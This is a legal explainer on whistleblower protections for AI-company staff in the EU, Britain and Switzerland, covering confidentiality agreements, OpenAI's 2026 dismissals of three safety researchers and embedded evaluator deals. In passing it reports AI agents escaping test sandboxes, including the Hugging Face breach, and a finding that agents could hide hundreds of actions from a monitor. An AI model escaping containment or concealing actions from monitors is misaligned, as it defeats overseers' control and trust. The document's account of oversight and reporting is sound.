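California's statutes don't protect a contractor who reads the overnight logs and reports them, but the law probably would if the contractor worked in Dublin. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. A person who sues a private employer therefore relies on the national statute, which may give more protection than the Directive requires but shouldn't give less. Britain has its own, older law, and Switzerland has no whistleblower statute for private companies.

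### Who can report, and about what

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of suppliers. It also covers people who have left the company or haven't joined it yet. If the engineer's company showed a job candidate a live test during an interview, and the candidate noticed agents browsing the web, the candidate could report it. The Directive also protects colleagues who help the reporter in confidence, and colleagues or relatives whom the company might punish instead.

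The Directive covers a narrower range of subjects. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection, personal data and network security. An employee who warns of a danger that involves no breach is protected only if national law goes further. But a "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so an employee can also report a company for exploiting a loophole.

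People who report need reasonable grounds to believe, at the time, that the information is true and that the Directive covers it. This is similar to California's "reasonable cause" standard.

### Inside the company, outside it, or in public

The Directive lets a reporter choose whether to go to the company first or straight to a national authority. Governments must encourage people to report to the company first when it can deal with the breach and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation.

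Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. If the engineer used it on 1 March, the company would have to acknowledge the report by 8 March and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement, so by 8 June at the latest. A national authority also has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Feedback means telling the person who made the report what action the company or authority has taken or plans to take, and why. The company can meet the deadline without fixing anything, so the engineer would still need the security report.

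The Directive is stronger than SB 53 on confidentiality. Only authorised staff may learn the reporter's identity without the reporter's consent, unless the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. The same rule covers any information that would let someone deduce who the reporter is, such as a log that only four people could have opened. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but someone who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected.

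Going public is harder. The Directive protects a public disclosure in three situations:

- The person has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

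Reporting only to the company and then posting the logs online doesn't meet the first condition, however long the company has ignored the report. The engineer would also struggle to meet the second condition on Thursday morning, because the company can still close the route then.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Its Article 87, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. A regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed many rules on high-risk systems, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it did not change Article 87 or the date it took effect.

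National law may not yet provide the protection in Article 87. The Directive lists the EU laws it covers in an annex, and the AI Act extended the Directive to breaches of the Act without adding the Act to that list. A national statute that copied the annex may therefore not mention the AI Act. A guide for whistleblowers on artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some countries may lag and suggests getting legal advice. National courts must read their own statutes in line with EU law as far as they can, so an employee might win anyway, but could have to bring the first case on the question.

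### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, launched a reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches*. For the first eight months, its users had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection, because Article 87 didn't yet apply.

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer the Office's questions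 without giving a name. The Commission also runs a complaints tool for the general public, which requires the sender's name and contact details, so an employee who used it by mistake would lose their anonymity.

There don't appear to be any published figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool or what came of their reports, so it's hard to say whether the tool works.

The Directive protects people who report to an EU body in the same way as people who report to a national authority. However, its deadlines bind national authorities, and the AI Office isn't one, so it is unclear whether someone would be entitled to go public if the Office didn't respond within three months. A cautious employee could also send the report to a national authority, to which the deadlines clearly apply.

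### Does the AI Act cover tests at all?

Article 87 protects reports of breaches of the AI Act, so its protection for reports of careless testing depends on whether such testing can breach the Act. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, but this exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

The Commission now has to decide how this applies to agents that escape. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies, which the companies sent on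 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act's text supports him well, because it defines real-world testing as a trial that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data, which poorly describes an accident.

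An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy, but the exemption depends on whether the company has released the model and doesn't mention where the damage occurs. The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, gives some support to counting internal use, because it excludes purely internal use only where the use doesn't affect people's rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty".

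Article 55 is probably the Commission's better argument. It requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its release or use. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. It would be odd for the Act to require a company to manage the risks of development but exempt everything the company does during development. Scannell's side could reply that Article 55 applies only once a company has put the model on the market, and that the July tests involved unreleased models. Unless the EU amends the Act, its Court of Justice will probably decide the question.

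### What the dispute means for someone who reports

Under the Directive, an employee must have had reasonable grounds, when they reported, to believe that it covered the information. They don't have to predict how the court will rule. Someone in Dublin who reported an escape like the one in July could point out that the Commission thinks the Act can apply. A later judgment for the companies shouldn't remove that person's protection, but the next person who reports such a test would find it much harder to show reasonable grounds.

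The engineer's own finding is a weaker case. The six agents fetched public web pages and, as far as anyone knows, affected nobody, so even the unnamed official's reading wouldn't cover them. The broken promise in the published framework, which made the letter to California's attorney general so strong, breaches Californian law rather than EU law, but it could still be useful evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, and companies can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55. If the engineer's company had made the same promise under the code, breaking it would suggest that the company wasn't managing its risks as Article 55 requires.

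The engineer could also make the report depend less on the AI Act by citing data protection law, which the Directive has always covered and which has no exemption for testing AI models. An open route to the internet may breach that law if the test machines held personal data. The report should therefore state what data was on the machines, whether any European organisation was affected, and which of the company's models are on sale in the EU.

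### British law

Britain left the EU's legal system before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added protections for whistleblowers to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker has to disclose information that they reasonably believe tends to show at least one of these:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
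- a danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- sexual harassment, which Parliament added in 2025
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

None of the categories in British law mentions AI, but two could cover many concerns about it. A danger to health or safety can qualify even if it affects only one person and involves no breach of law, so an engineer in London wouldn't have to meet SB 53's test of catastrophic risk. A disclosure about six agents reading web pages would still be a hard case, because the engineer would have to explain whose safety was at risk.

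The category of legal obligations is more useful here, because the British Act also covers obligations under foreign law. A London engineer could report that the American parent company had broken SB 53 or the EU AI Act. The Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) that a worker's belief can be reasonable even if the law turns out not to forbid what they reported. The engineer's disclosure could therefore be protected even if it is unclear whether the research exemption applies.

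The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this test in 2013, mainly to exclude private disputes over employment contracts. The courts have not made it very demanding. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), a manager at an estate agency complained that false accounts had reduced the commission of about 100 managers, including himself, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in his favour. A report that an AI company can't contain its agents should easily meet the test.

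The disclosure must also contain enough factual detail to show the wrongdoing, which the engineer's first chat message did not.

British law is narrower than the Directive about people. It covers employees, agency workers and many contractors who do the work personally, but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. In 2025 the Court of Appeal refused to extend it to an outside job applicant. (The National Health Service has its own rule for applicants.)

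### No British authority for AI

A worker needs only a reasonable belief to make a disclosure to their employer. If they go to a regulator instead, it must be a "prescribed person", meaning that it appears on an official list of regulators and the subjects each one covers. The worker must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's subjects and that the information is substantially true.

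No one on the list of prescribed persons appears to be responsible for AI as such. The data protection regulator covers personal data, the Health and Safety Executive covers dangers arising from work, and the Competition and Markets Authority covers consumer law. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters that another person or body on it covers. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and doesn't appear to be a prescribed person, although it would be the obvious place to send the engineer's logs.

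A disclosure to anyone else, including the EU's AI Office or California's attorney general, must pass stricter tests. Usually the worker must have already told the employer, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, and it must be reasonable to disclose to that recipient. The London engineer has told the managers and waited two weeks, so a letter to the AI Office might qualify for protection, but a tribunal would have to agree.

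### London, Dublin or Zurich

For an employee of an American company, protection depends mainly on where they normally work, and much less on where the company has its head office or servers. British whistleblower protection applies even if the employment contract says that Californian law governs it. Under EU rules, a choice of law can't deprive employees of the mandatory protections of the country where they habitually work. The Directive also forbids employers to make staff waive its protections, including through an arbitration agreement. An employee sent from San Francisco to London for three months is a harder case, because they may still normally work in California.

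Next, the employee should check which company employs them. The payslip often names a local subsidiary. If that subsidiary has only 40 workers, the Directive doesn't require it to run an internal channel but still protects its staff from retaliation. They can also report the parent company's conduct if they deal with it through their work.

| | London | Dublin | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Employment Rights Act 1996 | Protected Disclosures Act 2014, amended in 2022 to implement the Directive | General employment law and court decisions |
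| Contractors | Many | Yes | No specific protection |
| Job applicants | Generally no | Yes | No specific protection |
| A breach of the AI Act | Covered as a legal obligation | Covered | No specific rule |
| Straight to a national authority | Yes, if it is on the list for that subject | Yes | Usually only after the employer has failed to act |
| To the EU's AI Office | Stricter tests | Protected | Not protected, and possibly a crime |

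Of the three locations, Dublin offers whistleblowers the best protection. Irish law covers breaches of almost any legal obligation, so it matters little whether Ireland has updated its list of EU laws to include the AI Act. Irish law also has no public interest test.

Of the locations considered here, Zurich offers employees the least protection. Switzerland is outside the EU, and its parliament rejected a whistleblower bill in 2020. Swiss courts generally expect employees to report to their employer first, then to an authority, and to the public only as a last resort. The AI Office's whistleblower tool doesn't seem to exclude someone in Zurich who works for a provider, but the EU Whistleblower Directive wouldn't protect them in a Swiss court. Article 273 of the Swiss criminal code also makes it an offence to pass business secrets to a foreign authority. An engineer in Zurich would be wise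 to talk to a Swiss lawyer before sending any company logs to authorities in Brussels or California.

The Dublin engineer couldn't count on protection for the letter to California's attorney general either, because the Directive protects reports to the authorities of EU countries and to EU bodies. SB 53 might not help, since American statutes generally protect people who work in the United States. It would be safer to send the evidence to an Irish authority or the AI Office, and to get advice before writing to anyone in America. The charity Protect gives free legal advice to whistleblowers in Britain, and the Transparency Legal Advice Centre does the same in Ireland.

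## Sharing information outside the company: confidentiality, evaluators and the press

The engineer's letter to the attorney general describes an unreleased model, a test environment and what managers did about a fault in it. The engineer has almost certainly signed a contract to keep this information secret. The company probably can't use that contract to stop the letter, but it could use it against the engineer for sending the same information to a friend at METR or to a reporter.

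### What the contracts can forbid

A confidentiality agreement limits what information the engineer can share, usually even after leaving the company. It can stop the engineer from posting the network log online, giving a reporter the test settings or telling a rival how the model works. A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, including true criticism that reveals no secrets. A former employee who has signed one could breach it by telling an interviewer that the company is careless.

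Neither agreement can lawfully stop a person from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities or testifying under a subpoena. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, to stop promoting her book about the company. The following month she testified about Meta before a Senate subcommittee.

Since 2022, California has also barred companies from using exit agreements to stop former employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct the person reasonably believes is unlawful. Companies may still protect confidential information that doesn't involve such acts. Breaking a published safety framework might count as an unlawful act in the workplace, since SB 53 makes it unlawful, but nobody seems to have tested this in court.

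### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and never to mention the promise. People who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company.

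Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it to do so and was embarrassed by it. But the clause could deter people from speaking out even if OpenAI never used it, because few people will risk losing most of their savings. The company soon dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

The open letter that asked for a right to warn about AI followed in June. It called on companies not to make or enforce non-disparagement agreements, among other things. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* counts seven former and four current OpenAI employees among the signatories. All four current employees signed anonymously.

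In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful information. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The policy is a weak answer if the contracts contradicted it, because employees couldn't be sure which one the company would enforce.

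Members of Congress also wrote to Altman. Warren and Trahan asked about OpenAI's whistleblower protections to judge whether the federal government might need to intervene. Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and offer whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action over the agreements.

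### Laws that override a promise of secrecy

The complaint relied on the SEC's 2011 Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. Witnesses in KBR's internal investigations had to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interviews without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting to it, but KBR still paid $130,000 to settle. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards, so the rule can also apply to privately held AI developers. But it covers only securities law, so it wouldn't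 apply to a letter to California's attorney general about a network route.

A second law deals with trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress passed in 2016, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it from the public. This immunity covers any individual, including the contractors whom California's whistleblower statutes leave out.

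Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts or refer to a policy that explains it. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who never got the notice. The engineer can start by looking for this notice in their own contract.

The immunity has two gaps. It covers claims under trade secret law but doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. It also requires a suspected violation of law, whereas SB 53 lets covered employees report a catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken. A covered employee who reveals a trade secret in such a report might be protected from dismissal but not from a trade secret lawsuit.

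SB 53 closes much of the gap on contracts. It bans making or enforcing contracts, company rules or policies that block covered employees' protected disclosures or their disclosures under section 1102.5. If the engineer's contract required the legal department's permission before any contact with the attorney general, the company couldn't lawfully enforce that clause against a protected disclosure.

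### Describing a document or taking it

Telling the attorney general what the log contains is much safer for the engineer than sending a copy. An engineer who writes from memory discloses only what they choose to, but a copied folder may also contain personal data, passwords or designs unrelated to the complaint. The company's systems will probably record the copying too. The trade secret immunity does not excuse access that was itself unlawful.

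In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. Loftus argued that the immunity protected him. The judge refused to dismiss the case at that stage because the court didn't yet know everything Loftus had taken or whether he had used it only to report a violation. The judge also ordered him to return the documents.

Courts sometimes excuse copying. A year later, a federal judge in San Diego let an internal auditor at the bank BofI argue that he was justified in taking files to support his reports to regulators. But the auditor had to show in a lawsuit against his former employer that taking them was reasonable.

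The evidence is already in the security team's folder, so the engineer would do better to identify it in the letter than to copy it. The letter can give the report number, the name of the test run, the time of the copy and the hash of the log file. The hash reveals almost nothing about the log's contents, but the attorney general can use it to verify any copy the company later hands over. Copying is easier to justify if someone is about to delete the only evidence, but even then the engineer should ask a lawyer first.

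### The October 2026 dismissals

Some employees talk to outsiders as part of their job, and it can be hard to tell which conversations the job covers. This is central to the dispute over Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026.

The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times reprinted. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on the safety value of being able to read a model's chain of thought. Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, some AI workers discussed efforts to build models that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid this. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed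 it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, he shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Greenblatt also worked on the investigation. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

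On 1 September the news site The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff questioned several employees, including these three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

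The Journal broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI's statement that day, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, and described a pattern of misconduct. It didn't identify the information. The researchers have since described what OpenAI told each of them:

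| Researcher | OpenAI's reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through channels OpenAI hadn't approved | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

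On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated with directors and top executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied being the source for The Information. They asked OpenAI to bring in outside evaluators as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a further request for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups.

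OpenAI replied the next day, alleging a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (full text in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. It also endorsed the letter's point about readable reasoning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI would have voiced support for the recommendations whether or not it was sincere, so the endorsement is weak evidence about why it fired the people who wrote them.

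### What outsiders can and cannot judge

Nobody disputes that the three worked on safety, that Korbak was a contact for METR, or that OpenAI dismissed all three. Balesni and Korbak acknowledge that OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing Signal messages. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed them. Wang agrees that she opened the executive's email. OpenAI has said it had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to tell what it objected to.

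The public evidence doesn't show what OpenAI believes the researchers shared, whether anyone had authorised them to share it, or whether their safety work influenced the decision. OpenAI investigated after an apparent leak and questioned other employees, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply looking for critics to dismiss. But the three were unusually outspoken, and Korbak says he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

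OpenAI has a fair reason to say little publicly, since publishing evidence against former staff may expose private messages or the secret it wants to protect. But this doesn't justify withholding a written explanation from the employees themselves. Without one, they can't answer a specific charge, and their former colleagues can't learn what to avoid. Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. Only the dismissed researchers have reported this fear publicly, but it would be rational, since nobody has explained the rule.

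OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. By his account, relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, one of the company's objections was that he had told a think tank and a friend that advanced AI would probably become a government project. He said such conversations were normal at the company. An unwritten norm gives employees little protection, because the company can change its mind about it and the employee then has no document to point to.

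### An evaluator, a friend and an attorney general

Suppose METR is working inside the engineer's company. If METR's agreement covers agent tests and the company has cleared the engineer to talk to METR's staff, showing them the overnight log is authorised work. If the engineer sends the same log to a METR researcher over Signal because they are friends, it is an informal outside tip, even though the same person reads it. A letter to California's attorney general is a disclosure to an authority.

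| | Authorised work with an evaluator | Informal outside tip | Disclosure to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allows it | The company's permission | Usually nothing | A whistleblower statute |
| Does SB 53 name the recipient? | No | No | Yes, if it is California's attorney general or a federal authority |
| Can the company forbid it? | Yes, by changing the terms | Usually | No, if the disclosure meets the statute's tests |

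Working in the company's offices doesn't make an evaluator a recipient of protected disclosures under SB 53, because its staff normally have no authority over the employee and aren't covered employees themselves.

Korbak's Slack conversations with Greenblatt look like authorised work, since OpenAI had named him to the team that worked with METR. The dispute is about whether the Signal messages were part of that work. Neither side has mentioned a disclosure to an authority, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect the researchers' outside contacts, however good their motives were.

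The concerns they raised inside OpenAI, such as a warning to an executive about models that humans can't monitor, might be protected disclosures if they met SB 53's test for catastrophic risk. OpenAI can dismiss someone for sending an unauthorised message but not for giving a protected warning, so a court would have to decide which was the reason for the dismissal.

### What evaluators may hear from staff

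On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

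At a company with this rule, the engineer couldn't use the evaluator as a confidential channel. If an engineer who wasn't on the list informally mentioned the 212 requests to an evaluator, the company would soon become involved in the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, but asking for one particular engineer would also attract attention.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is partly sensible, because a casual remark may be wrong. It also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain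 its own limits as an essential part of the deal.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms of Transluce's work with the company. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take complaints about access directly to that committee. An employee's evidence could therefore reach the board through Transluce even if the public never sees it.

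Transluce states in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Korbak made the same criticism of the whole program, calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI has responded that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI wasn't giving the access it had committed to. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were ongoing. Neither has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

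In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR employee-like access and told employees they should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures. Engineers can apply this simpler rule without guessing, at least if the list of exceptions is short and clear. The October letter asked OpenAI for a similar rule.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Anthropic excludes architectures because it thinks they have a high risk of leaking. Stealing a model's weights requires copying an enormous file, but a researcher can explain the main idea behind a new architecture in a short conversation, so it is reasonable for a company to worry about informal chats. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says companies fear that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

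The same report includes a good example of keeping information secret for security reasons. In July and August, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it. Describing the flaw publicly before OpenAI fixed it could have helped attackers, and perhaps other agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. That last condition is hard to justify on security grounds, because readers can't attack anyone just by knowing that something was redacted.

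Companies must also protect personal data. Transcripts of a model's work may contain customers' conversations, medical questions or passwords, and those customers haven't agreed to let an employee send this information to a reporter.

These are good reasons to withhold details, but they seldom justify hiding that a problem exists. The engineer could write "agents reached the internet during a test that should have been sealed" without helping a thief or exposing a customer. The exact network rule is more sensitive, and the attorney general can ask for it later.

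### Lawyers, support groups and journalists

A lawyer is the safest outsider to talk to first. Trade secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to a lawyer about a suspected violation, and attorney-client privilege normally protects the conversation. The lawyer must represent the engineer, not the company.

A whistleblower support group can find such a lawyer, explain the options and put people with similar concerns in touch. Its other staff don't have the same legal position as a lawyer, so the engineer should describe the problem only in general terms until a lawyer is involved. "I work on test infrastructure and think my company has broken its framework" is enough for a first call. Support groups also take sides. After the dismissals, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, who help AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026)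 that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. They may be right, but the engineer needs advice from someone who will also point out the weaknesses in the case.

A journalist can make a problem public within days, and much of what is known about warnings inside AI companies comes from the press. But contacting a journalist carries the greatest legal risk. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had given information to a Seattle newspaper. It held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects only reports to the recipients listed in the Act, which don't include the press. SB 53 has a similar list. California courts generally can't hold journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source, but a company can still search its own systems, as OpenAI did in its leak investigation.

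### Resigning and speaking publicly

Some people avoid part of this risk by leaving first. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and later publicly resigned from Anthropic, told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had alarmed him. David Robinson left OpenAI around the beginning of October and called its risk culture inadequate, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

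A company can't dismiss former employees, but it can still sue them for disclosing confidential information, so they take less legal risk by sharing opinions than internal facts. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, took this approach in his Senate testimony that September. He said he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about advanced AI by itself, which he could say without revealing confidential information (Saunders, 2024).

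Coxon's resignation got far more attention than an internal report could have, but no one could tell from such a general warning which network route to close. The engineer would also lose access to the evidence on their last day of work, and would give up their salary and usually any unvested shares.

An engineer who wants to resign publicly and write to the attorney general should send the letter before resigning, because SB 53's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention people who have left the company.

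## After a disclosure: the authority's response, retaliation claims and remedies

The engineer's letter has reached California's attorney general, who may investigate the company or do nothing. If the company finds out about the letter and punishes the engineer, the engineer can sue whether or not the state opens a case, because legal protection doesn't depend on an authority agreeing with the disclosure.

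### What happens to the letter

The attorney general's office first has to decide whether the matter belongs there. SB 53 also lets covered employees use the state's whistleblower hotline. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. LawAI criticises California's external channels for having no confidentiality requirements at all. That seems too strong for the hotline, although its guarantee covers only the initial review, and an ordinary letter may have no such guarantee. SB 53 does exempt covered employees' reports from California's public records law, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* notes, so the company can't get the letter through a records request.

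The next question is whether the company has broken a law, because the attorney general may be unable to act on a letter that warns only of a danger. Passing the letter to the Office of Emergency Services wouldn't solve this, because that office also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior, according to LawAI.

An office that takes up the case can ask the company for documents, serve a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence), and ask a court to enforce it if the company resists. It can then negotiate a settlement or sue. It can also drop the matter at any stage without telling the engineer. Months of silence could mean the staff found the letter weak, are still working on it, or didn't understand it. The internal security report should stay open in the meantime.

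Nobody outside the attorney general's office knows how often it acts on disclosures from AI workers. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must each year report anonymous totals of disclosures from covered employees, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The totals will include only disclosures the office has reviewed, so they will leave out any backlog.

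### What the SEC's figures show

The SEC has run a whistleblower program for 15 years and publishes much more about it. It also pays. If a whistleblower's original information leads to a case with more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC awards 10% to 30% of the money it collects. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives these figures for fiscal years ending on 30 September:

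| Fiscal year | "Tips" received | Awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | About $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | About $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | More than $158 million | 348 |

The 2026 awards went to 65 people, an average of about $2.4 million each.

The number of tips the SEC receives is a poor guide to how many people are coming forward. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Without them, the total rose from roughly 10,000 to 15,000. It may keep rising, since whistleblower lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips, according to Jarvis's *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (2026).

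Dividing 65 awards by 26,000 tips also doesn't give the chance of success, because awards usually come years after the information and many useful tips never lead to sanctions above $1 million. Most people who apply for an award get nothing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid 48 people and issued final denials to 275, often because the enforcement staff never received the information or didn't use it. The fall in enforcement actions since 2023 matters more to a future whistleblower, because fewer cases now probably mean fewer awards later.

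Some of the program's rules affect when an employee should report to the SEC. The SEC may raise an award for someone who used the company's internal channel first, but it reduced eight awards in 2025 because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long to report. It pays nothing for information that someone sends only after the SEC has asked them about the subject, so an engineer who waits for a subpoena may be too late for an award.

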